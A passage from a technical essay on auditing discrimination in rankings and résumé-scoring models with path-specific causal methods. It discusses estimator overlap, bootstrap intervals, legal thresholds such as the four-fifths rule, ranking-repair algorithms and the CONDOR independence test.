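Each of the first two steps has a weighted correction. For the first, the auditor weights c+ applicants so that their experience matches that of c− applicants with the same postcode. For the second, the auditor weights c− applicants so that their postcodes match those of c+ applicants. The estimator is still called "doubly robust" because, as *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables* (2024) explains, the term refers to two sets of fitted models. These are the regressions and the weights, and the estimate approaches the true value if either all the regressions or all the weights approach theirs.

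### A profile found in only one group

All four estimators need overlap. If the eight c+ applicants with neither an affluent postcode nor experience had never applied, there would be no c+ applicants to compare with the 35 c− applicants who have that profile.

An auditor who counts within profiles has to drop these 35 people. The direct effect for the other 65 is 4.9 points, which is correct for them but doesn't describe all of c−. An auditor who drops the 35 from the c+ average but still subtracts the full c− average would report 11.3 points.

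A regression supplies a score for the missing profile, but that score depends on the model's form, and the data cannot be used to check it. An additive equation gives 74 + 62 − 82 = 54, which happens to be correct. A decision tree that grouped the missing profile with inexperienced applicants from affluent areas would give 62, and the direct effect would rise to 7.4 points. Grouping it with experienced applicants from elsewhere would give 74 and a direct effect of 11.6 points.

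Weighting cannot represent the missing profile because there is no c+ applicant with that profile to weight. For the same reason, the doubly robust estimator relies on the regression's extrapolation.

A nearly empty profile also makes the estimate unstable. If only one c+ applicant had this profile, that person would stand for 35 people, and a score 10 points higher would raise the estimated effect by 3.5 points. Analysts often limit such weights by clipping, which replaces very small or large estimated probabilities of group membership with less extreme ones. If the auditor set a minimum of 10% for the probability of belonging to c+, this applicant would stand for only 9 people. The estimate would be steadier, but it would give little weight to the c− applicants who are hardest to match.

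Auditors should report how many people have no counterpart in the other group. If they can run the scoring program, they can still estimate the direct effect for these people by submitting the missing profiles.

### Merging rare categories

In the German Credit data, the number of applicants per profile falls quickly as attributes are added. Even if the seven attributes that Wu and colleagues kept besides age had only two values each, each age group would have 128 profiles, with an average of about four applicants per profile.

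Merging categories is a common remedy. In their tests of résumé screeners, Yu and colleagues group the American states into four regions and reduce seven levels of education to three. They replace first names with labels for how typical each name is of a gender and an age group, and they replace surnames with labels for race.

Merging categories makes estimates more stable, but it treats different people as alike. Suppose an employer gives 10 points for an address in district B and none for district A. Fifteen of the 20 applicants from c+ live in B, but only 5 of the 20 from c− do. If the auditor merges the districts, c+ applicants score on average 5 points more than c− applicants who appear to have the same address. The estimator assigns those points to the direct effect, although they come entirely from addresses.

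The same can happen with names. If a screener responds to differences between names in the same category, part of the effect through names will look like a direct effect of gender. An auditor can check for this by repeating the analysis with finer categories. If the estimated direct effect shrinks, part of it was probably an effect through names.

### Bootstrap intervals

A different sample of 200 applicants would have produced a different estimate. The bootstrap uses the existing sample to gauge how much the estimate would vary. The auditor draws 200 applicants from the 200 on file, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then repeats the whole estimation on this new sample, including fitting the regressions and weights. After, say, 500 rounds of drawing and estimating, the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates serves as a 95% confidence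 interval.

If scores vary around each profile's average with a standard deviation of 10, the interval around the direct effect of 4.6 points would run from roughly 0.8 to 8.4. With 2,000 applicants, it would run from about 3.4 to 5.8.

Published audits sometimes omit uncertainty intervals. Mahajan reports that a model predicts high incomes 20.3 percentage points less often for women than for men, and attributes 16.5 points of the gap to the direct effect and 3.9 to the indirect effect, but gives no interval for either.

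An interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling people, not for errors from a wrong causal graph or a hidden common cause. It also does not reveal a lack of overlap, because a profile missing from the sample is missing from every resample too. A regression may assign that profile nearly the same wrong score each time, making the interval narrow and misleading.

### Pulse oximeters and ventilation

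*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to hospital decisions. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood without a blood sample, and tends to read too high for people with dark skin. The paper examines whether this error affects how often, and for how long, intensive-care patients receive invasive ventilation.

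In the graph, race is the protected attribute, and age, sex and earlier illness are confounders. There are two sets of mediators. The first contains laboratory results and vital signs taken after admission. The second contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate oxygen measurement from arterial blood, and the difference between these two measurements. The first set may affect the second.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues isolate the path through the oxygen measurements by comparing the average outcome if all patients were Black with the average if the oxygen measurements, and nothing else, responded as though those patients were white. The second average requires a three-step chain like the one for experience above.

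Zhang, Jung and colleagues used two collections of American hospital records. The eICU database supplied 37,222 admissions from hospitals across the country, including about 4,000 Black patients. MIMIC-IV supplied 4,897 admissions from one hospital in Boston, including about 400 Black patients. They split each sample into five parts, fitted the regressions and weights with boosted decision trees, and clipped probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

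Weights of up to 10,000 could still occur. Dividing the weights by their average, a step known as self-normalisation, cut the standard error from 17.6 percentage points to 0.4 in tests on simulated patients modelled on MIMIC-IV. In another simulation, where the true effect was −0.163, the chain of regressions alone missed it by 15% and the doubly robust estimators by 4%.

| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
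|---|---|---|
| Rate of ventilation (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation (hours) | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

A positive number means more frequent or longer ventilation for Black patients. Zhang, Jung and colleagues conclude that the path has little effect on who receives ventilation but makes ventilation last longer, especially in Boston. They suggest that doctors may rely on other information when deciding whether to ventilate. They also find that leaving out the laboratory results and vital signs could exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

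The intervals in the table are surprisingly narrow. In the simulation, the standard error was 0.4 points with samples of 32,000 patients, yet the interval from 4,897 real patients extends only 0.1 points either side of the estimate. The paper describes the intervals as 95% confidence intervals over 500 bootstrap samples. They may reflect the uncertainty in the *average* of the 500 estimates, which is about 22 times (√500) smaller than the uncertainty in a single estimate. In that case, the interval for the 7.4-hour estimate should extend about 11 hours either way, and none of the four effects would be distinguishable from zero. Until this is clear, the difference between 2.3 and 7.4 hours is weak evidence that the hospitals differ.

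Zhang, Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the graph, and that the effect is not identified if something unmeasured influences both sets of mediators. An unrecorded lung disease could do this. They consider only the first ventilation, do not model how a patient's condition and treatment affect each other over time, and had few arterial measurements to match with oximeter readings. Because the path also includes the patient's true oxygen level, some of the effect may reflect real differences in patients' health, which a better oximeter would not remove.

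### Testing many paths at once

Audits usually test more than one path. If an auditor tests 20 paths that have no effect, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 64%.

Yu and colleagues examine 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. For each combination they estimate five effects, and they call an effect significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. If all 600 effects were zero, about 30 would still appear significant. One pattern they identify, a significant effect through qualifications but not through proxies or the direct path, appears in 6 of the 120 combinations. If all the effects were zero and the three intervals were independent, this pattern would appear by chance in about 5.

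Many of the effects in Yu and colleagues' study are clearly real, so this calculation does not explain their results as a whole. It does mean that a rare pattern needs more support than a few cases. Yu and colleagues also treat an effect as negligible when its interval includes zero, but a wide interval around zero may also include large effects.

The simplest correction for testing several paths divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This makes each interval about a fifth wider with three paths and roughly twice as wide with 600. Auditors can preserve more precision by naming the few paths that matter before they see the data. They should also count the alternative graphs, cut-offs and groupings they tried, since each gives another chance of a false finding.

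### Scores fitted from one ranking

The ordinary bootstrap treats each person's score as a separate observation. That is reasonable when the employer marks each application independently, but a score reconstructed from a ranking depends on the other people ranked.

If an employer ranks all 50 members of c+ above all 50 members of c−, the average positions are 25.5 and 75.5. Any other 100 applicants ranked in this way would also have averages exactly 50 places apart, so the difference has no sampling error. But an auditor who treated the positions as independent would calculate a standard error of about 2.9 places and report an interval from 44 to 56.

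In other situations the usual interval is too narrow. Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2023), in *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions*, study regressions of one rank on another, such as a child's position in the income distribution on the parents'. They prove that the usual standard errors can be too large or too small because they ignore the error in the ranks themselves. A larger sample does not fix this, since the error in the ranks shrinks no faster than the other sampling error. The bootstrap gives correct intervals, but only if the researcher recalculates the ranks in every resample instead of reusing the original ones.

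Their proof does not cover Bradley-Terry scores. But the scores fitted to a single complete order are close to equally spaced, so they behave much like ranks, and the same precaution makes sense. In each resample, the auditor should:

1. draw people with replacement and keep them in their original order;
2. refit the Bradley-Terry model, with the same starting values, penalty and stopping rule each time;
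3. recalculate the effects from the new scores.

If a person is drawn twice in a resample, the two copies tie in the ranking, so the auditor also needs a rule for ties, such as counting half a win for each copy. If an algorithm chose the causal graph, the auditor should rerun the algorithm on each resample too, since another sample might have produced different arrows.

The interval still describes only how the estimate might have changed with different applicants. Measuring how differently the same recruiter would have ranked the same people on another day would require a second ranking.

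### An estimate of 0.055 against a limit of 0.05

Wu and colleagues found indirect discrimination of 0.055 in the first German Credit ranking, just above their limit of 0.05, but reported no interval for this estimate.

A 95% interval would lie wholly above the limit only if it extended less than 0.005 either side of the estimate, which is hard to achieve with 1,000 people. Suppose the two age groups were the same size, 60% of one and 40% of the other owned their homes, and the auditor knew exactly how much home ownership added to the score. Uncertainty about the two percentages alone would give an interval from about 0.038 to 0.072. If the true effect were 0.055, more than a quarter of samples of this size would give an estimate below the limit. The auditor would need about 11,000 people to narrow the interval enough.

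The real uncertainty is probably greater, because Wu and colleagues also had to estimate the value of housing, the causal graph and the scores. The known error of 0.026 in the second ranking is about five times the margin of 0.005.

Housing certainly influenced the first ranking, but the estimate does not show that the effect was larger than the limit of 0.05, just as an estimate of 0.045 would not have shown that it was smaller. When a confidence interval includes the limit, an auditor should conclude that the data cannot show whether the effect is above or below it, as *PC-Fairness* does for bounds.

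## How large an effect counts as discrimination

Zhang and colleagues let the user choose the threshold τ for counting an estimated effect as discrimination. They give 0.05 as an example and attribute it to the British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. Wu and colleagues, who are the same three people, used 0.05 for German Credit but attributed it to the view of the gender pay gap taken by Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

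### Where the 5% came from

Section 1 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* defined discrimination without setting a percentage. Direct discrimination meant treating a woman less favourably, by any amount, on the ground of her sex. For indirect discrimination, the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement had to be "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men.

British judges did not read this phrase as a 5% rule. In *London Underground v Edwards* (1998), all 2,023 male train drivers could work a new shift pattern, as could 20 of the 21 women. The Court of Appeal accepted this difference of 4.8 percentage points as considerable. A year later, in *Seymour-Smith*, the European Court of Justice doubted that the proportion of women who met a requirement, 68.9%, was considerably smaller than the 77.4% of men who did, a difference of 8.5 points. Parliament has since replaced the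 *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* with the *Equality Act 2010*, under which the test is whether a rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

In its advice on equal pay audits, the Commission recommends that employers look for an explanation when men's and women's pay for equal work differs by 5% or more, or when gaps of 3% or more form a pattern. A 5% gap is therefore a reason to investigate, and it may have a good explanation.

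The two papers also apply 0.05 to different quantities. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a change in the probability of a favourable decision, so their limit is 5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues divide the effect on the score by the average score of c+, so their limit is 5% of that average.

A 5% tolerance is hard to defend for direct discrimination. Suppose the ranker of the ten job applicants adds 0.1 points to the score of each member of c+. Their average score rises from 2.1 to 2.2, so the direct effect is 4.5% of the new average, below the limit. But u4, u5 and u9 all have an average mark of 3.0. If the company hires six people and breaks ties at random, u9 has a two-in-three chance of a job without the bonus and no chance with it, solely because of race.

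### The four-fifths rule

The best-known American threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer who hires 30% of male applicants would have to hire at least 24% of female applicants to meet this threshold.

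The agencies allowed exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), technical guidance on selection tools that use AI, called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb. The agency took that document off its website in January 2025.

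An employer whose selection procedure falls below four-fifths can still defend it by showing that it is valid for the job. The Guidelines are stricter about ranking than about pass marks, so evidence that justifies using a test to screen people out may not justify ranking them by it.

The rule compares whole groups, so it combines the effects of every path. An auditor could apply it to the direct path alone by comparing the selection rate of c− applicants with the rate they would have if the employer scored them as members of c+. In the employer example, again with a standard deviation of 10 within each profile, the ratio is 0.83 at a cut-off of 60, which passes, and 0.48 at a cut-off of 85, which fails. The selection rates differ by 11.0 and 5.6 percentage points respectively, so the employer would exceed a limit of 5 points in both cases.

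Ratios also depend on whether one counts favorable or unfavorable results. If 99% of one group and 95% of another pass a safety check, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.96, but the second group fails five times as often.

#### Its status in 2026

The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, June 2026) acknowledges that the Guidelines are still in effect but concludes that they are unconstitutional. Much of its criticism concerns what an employer must do after finding an adverse impact. An employer who wants to validate a test must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study.

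The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but such dates are only estimates. The latest reported step is the White House review that Law360 described. The Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026)).

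Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII, but employers would lose an official method for defending a test. According to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts would still find the Guidelines persuasive. Other agencies could continue to apply them.

### New York City's impact ratio

The four-fifths rule requires a selection rate, but many hiring programs only produce scores. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers both tools that select candidates and tools that score them. Employers who use automated hiring tools must commission an independent audit every year and publish an impact ratio for each group, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring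 group.

This measure suits rankings well because it depends only on who is above the median, so adding points to every score or stretching the scale doesn't change it. But like the four-fifths rule, it does not separate the paths. In the employer example, with groups of equal size, 36% of c− and 64% of c+ score above the median, so the ratio is 0.57. If the employer stopped using group membership and scored everyone as a member of c−, the ratio would rise to 0.76. If the employer also ignored postcodes, the ratio would be 0.87, and the remaining difference would be due to experience.

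An auditor who used the four-fifths threshold would therefore still fail the employer after all direct discrimination had ended, and would not learn that postcodes were responsible.

### Intervals that exclude zero

Yu and colleagues test whether a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the result depends heavily on the amount of data. In the employer example, an estimate of 3.5 points would not be significant with 200 applicants, because the interval extends about 3.8 points either way. With 100,000 applicants, the interval extends less than 0.2 points either way, so even an estimate of 0.2 points would be significant.

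A small employer could thus avoid a finding of discrimination even if its bias were much stronger than that of a large employer found to discriminate. The test shows whether the data are strong enough to establish an effect, but judging whether the effect is large enough to matter is a separate step.

For direct discrimination, the first question may be enough, since the law has no general allowance for treating people a little worse because of race. Size matters more for indirect discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel observes that nearly every employment practice has at least some adverse impact on some protected group, so with enough data an auditor would find a statistically significant effect for almost every practice.

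### Dividing by the average score

Dividing an effect by the average score of c+ can be arbitrary for recorded scores as well as reconstructed ones. In the original postcode example, the direct effect is 4.6 points and the postcode effect is 3.0. If the employer added 50 points to every score, or subtracted 50, both effects would stay the same, but the average would change and so would the result of the division.

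| Scores | Average of c+ | Direct effect | Postcode effect | Above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 subtracted | 22.4 | 20.5% | 13.4% | Both |
| As recorded | 72.4 | 6.4% | 4.1% | Direct only |
| 50 added | 122.4 | 3.8% | 2.5% | Neither |

The applicants are in the same order in all three rows, and the same people are hired. Yet an employer could clear itself of both direct and indirect discrimination by adding 50 points to every applicant's score.

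Pay does not have this problem. A salary of zero means earning nothing, so adding £50,000 to every salary would not be a mere change of scale. A 5% difference in pay therefore has a definite meaning, but the Commission's figure lost that meaning when Wu and colleagues applied it to scores.

Dividing the direct effect by the spread of the scores works better. If scores vary around each profile's average with a standard deviation of 10, the direct effect is 0.46 standard deviations. This figure does not change if the employer adds a constant to every score or multiplies them all by the same positive number.

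Another approach is to report what share of the gap each path accounts for. In *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) argue that most discrimination measures can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and so cannot serve as proportions. They propose three measures, including the proportion of total discrimination that direct discrimination explains.

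Dividing one effect by another would not achieve this. In the employer example, the direct effect is 43% of the total effect. But for the ranker that gave c+ a 2-point bonus, the direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.1, so the "share" is 2,000%. Even a proper proportion would not show whether an effect is large, because direct discrimination can account for all of a trivial gap.

### From scores to selection

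The effect on selection has a fixed scale, since a change of 5 percentage points in the chance of a job means the same whatever the scoring system. Wu and colleagues therefore ask how small the effect on the score must be to keep the effect on selection below τ. They assume that scores within each profile are normal with the same standard deviation σ, that members of c+ never have a lower average than members of c− with the same profile, and that the cut-off is above every profile's average. The direct effect on selection is then at most τ if

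direct effect on score ≤ 2√2 · (τ − β) · σ / α

The printed theorem refers to the indirect effect on selection, but the proof concerns the direct effect. The numbers α and β describe a straight line just above the curve used to calculate normal probabilities. They depend on the largest direct effect in any profile. In the employer example, that effect is 6 points, α is 1.112 and β is 0.0014. With σ = 10 and τ = 0.05, the limit is 1.24 points.

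#### A simpler bound

A limit based on the height of the normal curve gives almost the same result. Under this limit, a direct effect of δ points changes selection by at most 0.4 · δ / σ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives δ = 0.125σ, or 1.25 points for the employer. This limit is slightly more generous than the theorem's and holds for any cut-off, including one below the averages. For very small effects the two limits coincide, because α approaches 2/√π and β approaches zero.

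It also shows how different the two versions of the 5% rule are. Five per cent of the average score of c+ is 3.6 points. A direct effect of that size could change the selection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

#### The same shift at different cut-offs

An employer can keep the effect on selection below 5 points and still fail the four-fifths test. Suppose that all applicants have the same profile and that treating c− as c+ would raise their scores by 0.125σ.

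| Selection rate of c− | Rate if scored as c+ | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 12.4% | 2.4 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

As the cut-off rises, the difference shrinks but the ratio gets worse, because the normal curve falls proportionally faster towards its end. At a selection rate of 2%, the shift moves only 0.7% of c− applicants across the cut-off, but they would increase the number selected by a third.

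New York's ratio would not reveal this. For two equally large groups that differ only by this shift, it would be 0.90, because it uses only the median as a cut-off. For a job that one applicant in fifty gets, an auditor should calculate the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off.

#### Indirect effects

Wu and colleagues give a similar theorem for indirect effects, but the printed condition cannot be right. One of its terms contains the highest average score in c+. Adding 50 points to every score would therefore change the condition but could not change who is selected.

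An indirect effect can also change selection rates substantially while leaving the average score unchanged. Suppose everyone in c− has a profile with an average score of 60, while half of c+ have profiles with an average of 40 and half have profiles with an average of 80. The employer ignores group membership, and σ is 10. The indirect effect on the score is zero, but with a cut-off of 80, the employer selects 2% of c− and 25% of c+. An auditor concerned with selection through disallowed mediators therefore has to measure the effect on selection directly.

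### What employers do to meet a threshold

A threshold can change behaviour in unintended ways. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that disparate-impact liability encourages decisions by race, and it relies mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) for support. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better and it feared a lawsuit if it used them. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful, because the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit.

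This objection has less force against a path-specific threshold. An employer can meet the four-fifths rule by secretly adding points for the disfavoured group, but a path-based audit would show that bonus as a direct effect in the group's favour. Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues test for effects in both directions to avoid reverse discrimination. To pass the direct-effect test, the employer has to stop using group membership, or at least keep its average effect small.

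### Repairing a ranking with FRank

Wu and colleagues also propose an algorithm, FRank, that changes a ranking until its direct and indirect effects are within the threshold. It works on the average score μ of each combination of group and profile:

1. Find new averages μ′ that satisfy the limits and are as close as possible to the old ones, by minimising the sum of (μ − μ′)²/σ² over all the combinations.
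2. Change each person's score by the amount that their combination's average changed: s′ = s + (μ′ − μ).
3. Sort everyone by the new scores.

People with the same group and profile keep their order, since their scores all move by the same amount.

The limits apply only to averages over profiles, so the repaired ranking can still treat individuals differently because of their group. Suppose we apply FRank's first step to the employer example, limit only the direct effect, set τ to zero and give every combination the same σ. The algorithm subtracts 2.8 points from c+ applicants outside the affluent areas and adds 2.8 to c− applicants there. Inside the affluent areas, it subtracts and adds 1.2 points. The c+ applicants originally had an advantage of 4 points outside these areas and 6 inside. After the repair, they are 1.6 points behind comparable c− applicants outside and 3.6 points ahead inside.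 These differences average zero over the postcodes of c−, so the measured direct effect is zero. Scoring everyone with the c− formula would have removed the direct effect for each applicant.

#### How far people move

Wu and colleagues applied FRank to the German Credit ranking that included age, with several values of τ. They measured how much the ranking changed using Spearman's footrule distance, which adds up the number of places each person moves, and Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of people whose order reverses.

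Two tables label the distances inconsistently. For τ = 0.05, one gives 24,602 as the Kendall distance and 72,938 as the footrule distance, and the other gives the reverse. The larger number must be the footrule distance, because the total number of places moved is never less than the number of reversed pairs, which is the Kendall distance. Swapping two neighbours reverses one pair and moves two people by one place each, so the footrule distance can be at most twice the Kendall distance. Here it is about three times as large, so 24,602 is too small and appears to be half the true number of reversed pairs. About 49,000 of the 499,500 pairs, or 10%, probably changed order.

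Dividing the footrule distance by the 1,000 applicants gives the average number of places moved.

| Limit (τ) | Direct effect left | Indirect effect left | Average move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.055 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.055 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 73 |
| 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 124 |

Tightening the limit from 0.05 to zero moves people by another 51 places on average, which is more than was needed to reduce the direct effect from 0.231 to 0.100. FRank also leaves as much discrimination as the limit permits.

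Wu and colleagues compared FRank with two algorithms that aim at statistical parity. FairGen mixes the groups in a chosen proportion, and FA\*IR moves protected candidates up wherever a top portion contains too few of them. On the ranking that included age, FairGen moved people by 45 places on average and left a direct effect of 0.234. FA\*IR moved them by 56 places and left a direct effect of 0.077. FRank moved them by 73 places, the most of the three, so I disagree with Wu and colleagues that its loss was "relatively small", but only FRank met both limits.

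FairGen did worst on the ranking by credit amount, where Wu and colleagues had found almost no discrimination. It moved people by 83 places and raised the direct effect from 0.005 to 0.250. FRank made no changes to that ranking. When groups differ in permitted ways, forcing them into equal proportions requires treating similar people differently.

The number of places moved is a doubtful measure of how much the repair harms the ranking, however. The original ranking used age, so correcting for that is bound to move people, and some of this movement is the purpose of the repair. A better test, which Wu and colleagues do not report, would be whether the borrowers ranked highly after the repair repay their loans.

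### Lost accuracy along each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure cost by how much worse a score predicts an outcome. Their *path-specific excess loss* is the increase in prediction error from removing the effect along one path. They illustrate it with a linear model. With group membership C equal to 0 or 1 equally often, experience X and an appraisal mark Y, it is

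X = βC + noise

Y = αC + γX + noise

The most accurate score is αC + γX. Removing the direct effect leaves γX, which raises the mean squared error by α²/2. Removing the indirect effect as well means ignoring experience, because any use of it would transmit the effect of group membership. This adds

βγ(2α + βγ)/2 + γ²σ²

where σ² is the variance of experience within each group. (The paper has α in place of 2α, but expanding the square gives 2α.)

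Suppose α = 2, β = 1, γ = 3 and σ = 1. Removing the direct effect closes 2 points of the gap and adds 2 to the error. Removing the indirect effect closes 3 points and adds 19.5. Plečko and Bareinboim compare such changes by dividing the reduction in the gap by the increase in error, which gives 1 for the direct path and about 0.15 for the indirect one. An auditor could use these ratios to see which removal reduces accuracy least for a given reduction in the gap.

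Ignoring differences in experience between members of the same group accounts for 9 of the 19.5, although those differences contribute nothing to the gap. An employer could keep that information by scoring people on γ(X − βC), their experience compared with the average for their group. The groups would then have equal average scores, and the total increase in error would be 12.5, instead of 21.5 when the effects along every path are zero. But a member of c+ would score 3 points less than a member of c− with the same experience, which is a direct effect.

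The accuracy lost by removing one path depends on which other paths have already been removed, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the loss over the possible orders of removal. The effects themselves can be averaged in the same way. On several real datasets, they find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Some earlier studies had found little or no trade-off. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that these studies often used standards that a perfect prediction can satisfy, such as equal error rates, whereas a perfect prediction of Y would still carry the effects of C on Y.

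The size of the loss in accuracy could matter in court. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, a large enough loss has helped to justify a practice as a business necessity in some rulings of the European Court of Justice. But accuracy is measured against the recorded outcome, which may itself be biased. If supervisors mark members of c− down by 2 points, α is 2 because of their bias. The error added by removing the direct effect is then only disagreement with biased marks, and the employer loses nothing of value.

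### Constraints that nobody would choose

A more radical criticism is that causal fairness constraints can produce decisions that everyone would want to change. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues made this argument in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), using university admissions as an example. They considered people who value both academic preparation and diversity, or are neutral about one of them. They proved that for almost any distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies common causal definitions of fairness has an unconstrained alternative that all these people would prefer. In Plečko and Bareinboim's summary, there is almost always another policy with higher utility and the same gap between the groups. Under one prominent definition, the university would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

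The reason is easiest to see with two applicants from the same group, the members of c− with 8 and 6 years of experience, where the difference came from their neighbourhoods. Kilbertus and colleagues' correction for the influence of neighbourhood gives both the same score. If the employer has one job and decides by lot, the less experienced applicant gets it half the time. Always hiring the more experienced one would improve the expected quality of the work without reducing the number of people hired from c−, so the constraint makes the employer worse off without helping the disfavoured group.

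This is a serious objection to rules that discard information about differences within a group, but it applies less to some causal methods. Chiappa and Gillam's correction, for example, would keep these two applicants 2 years apart.

"Almost any" also has a technical meaning here: it excludes exact coincidences, such as a disallowed mediator that has no effect on performance. But claimants often allege that the mediator has no such effect. If neither group membership nor postcode affects how well people do the job, an employer who ranks on experience alone removes both effects and hires better workers. If they slightly affect performance, a better policy than ranking on experience alone may exist, but it may be only slightly better.

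The preferred alternative may also be unlawful. An institution generally needs a separate cut-off for each group to select the best people from each while keeping the numbers from each group the same. Title VII does not allow separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Finally, the proof covers only people who judge a policy by who gets in. It does not cover someone who objects to losing a place because of her race, even if the policy improves both preparation and diversity. Laws against direct discrimination protect her without requiring her to show that ending the practice would make anyone else better off.

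## Audits of opaque rankings and of models that score résumés

People outside a company can rarely see how its software ranks applicants. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a supplier of AI screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). An auditor in such a dispute may have only the applicants' details and the final order. Ferrara and colleagues designed the CONDOR method for this situation. When the ranker is a language model that anyone can run, an auditor can instead write résumés and have the model score them, as Yu and colleagues do with PopResume.

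### What remains after the task-relevant features

CONDOR needs the ranking, each candidate's protected attributes, and a list of task-relevant features. It tests whether position in the ranking is unrelated to the protected attributes among candidates with the same task-relevant features.

The six candidates whose employer added 10 points for members of c+ finished in alternating order by group, with a member of c+ first. The correlation between group and position is only 0.29 in absolute value, because members of c− had better marks. If we use one straight line to predict each candidate's position from their mark and another to predict their group from their mark, the correlation between the errors of the two predictions is 0.998 in absolute value. Group membership therefore accounts for almost all the variation in position that remains after allowing for marks.

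CONDOR does this without assuming straight lines:

1. For every pair of candidates, it calculates how similar they are in task-relevant features, in protected attributes and in position. This gives three square tables of similarities.
2. It removes from the tables for C and for position whatever the task-relevant features can predict. To do so, it multiplies each table on both sides by M = I − K(K + nεI)⁻¹. Here K is the table for the task-relevant features, n is the number of candidates, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number, 0.001 by default, that keeps the calculation stable.
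3. It turns the remaining similarities into distances and calculates their distance correlation. This is high if pairs of candidates who are far apart in what remains of C are also far apart in what remains of their positions.

The result lies between 0 and 1 and has no sign, so it does not show which group gained. Ferrara and colleagues also warn that values from different datasets are not comparable. An auditor therefore cannot compare the result with a threshold τ, as they could with an effect measured in points.

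To test whether a result could be due to chance, CONDOR keeps the features and the ranking fixed and simulates everyone's protected attribute, C, using a model that predicts C from the task-relevant features. The simulated values are related to those features in the same way as the real values, but they cannot have influenced the ranking. Ferrara and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. If 12 of the simulated results are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.012. They reject independence if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The p-value is exact only if the model for C is correct.

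### Three verdicts from two tests

A second test checks whether position is related to C when nothing is held fixed. Together the two tests give a verdict:

| Group and position overall | Group and position, given the task-relevant features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | No influence |
| Related | Unrelated | Indirect influence |
| Related | Related | Direct influence |
| Unrelated | Related | "Causally impossible" |

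The verdicts rest on three assumptions: the task-relevant features affect the ranking, the ranking does not affect them, and nothing causes C.

The combination in the last row is possible. The six candidates come close to it, since group and position are only weakly related overall but almost perfectly related once we allow for marks. The proof assumes that whenever a causal route connects two variables, the data will show a relationship between them. This assumption fails if two routes cancel out. Suppose an employer scores applicants by their experience relative to their own group's average. If experience varies equally widely in both groups, the ranking is unrelated to group overall, even though the employer uses group membership to score every applicant. An auditor who finds this combination should suspect a direct effect that offsets an indirect one.

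### Tests on rankings with a known bias

Ferrara and colleagues first simulated sets of 1,000 candidates with scores of the form

score = (1 − β) · (task-relevant part) + β · (protected part) + noise

Any β above zero means that C is used directly. CONDOR detected no direct influence when β was zero, and its p-values were below or close to 0.05 when β was higher. Partial distance correlation, a rival method, indicated direct influence in nearly every setting, including those that had none.

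The simulations also varied how closely the task-relevant features followed C, using a number γ between 0 and 1. Under the paper's formula, the features are unrelated to C when γ is 1, but its discussion of the results describes γ = 1 as the case where the features contain all the information in C. These descriptions imply opposite verdicts when β is positive, so the results at γ = 1 are hard to interpret. If the features determined C, no test could detect direct use of it, because candidates with the same features would always belong to the same group.

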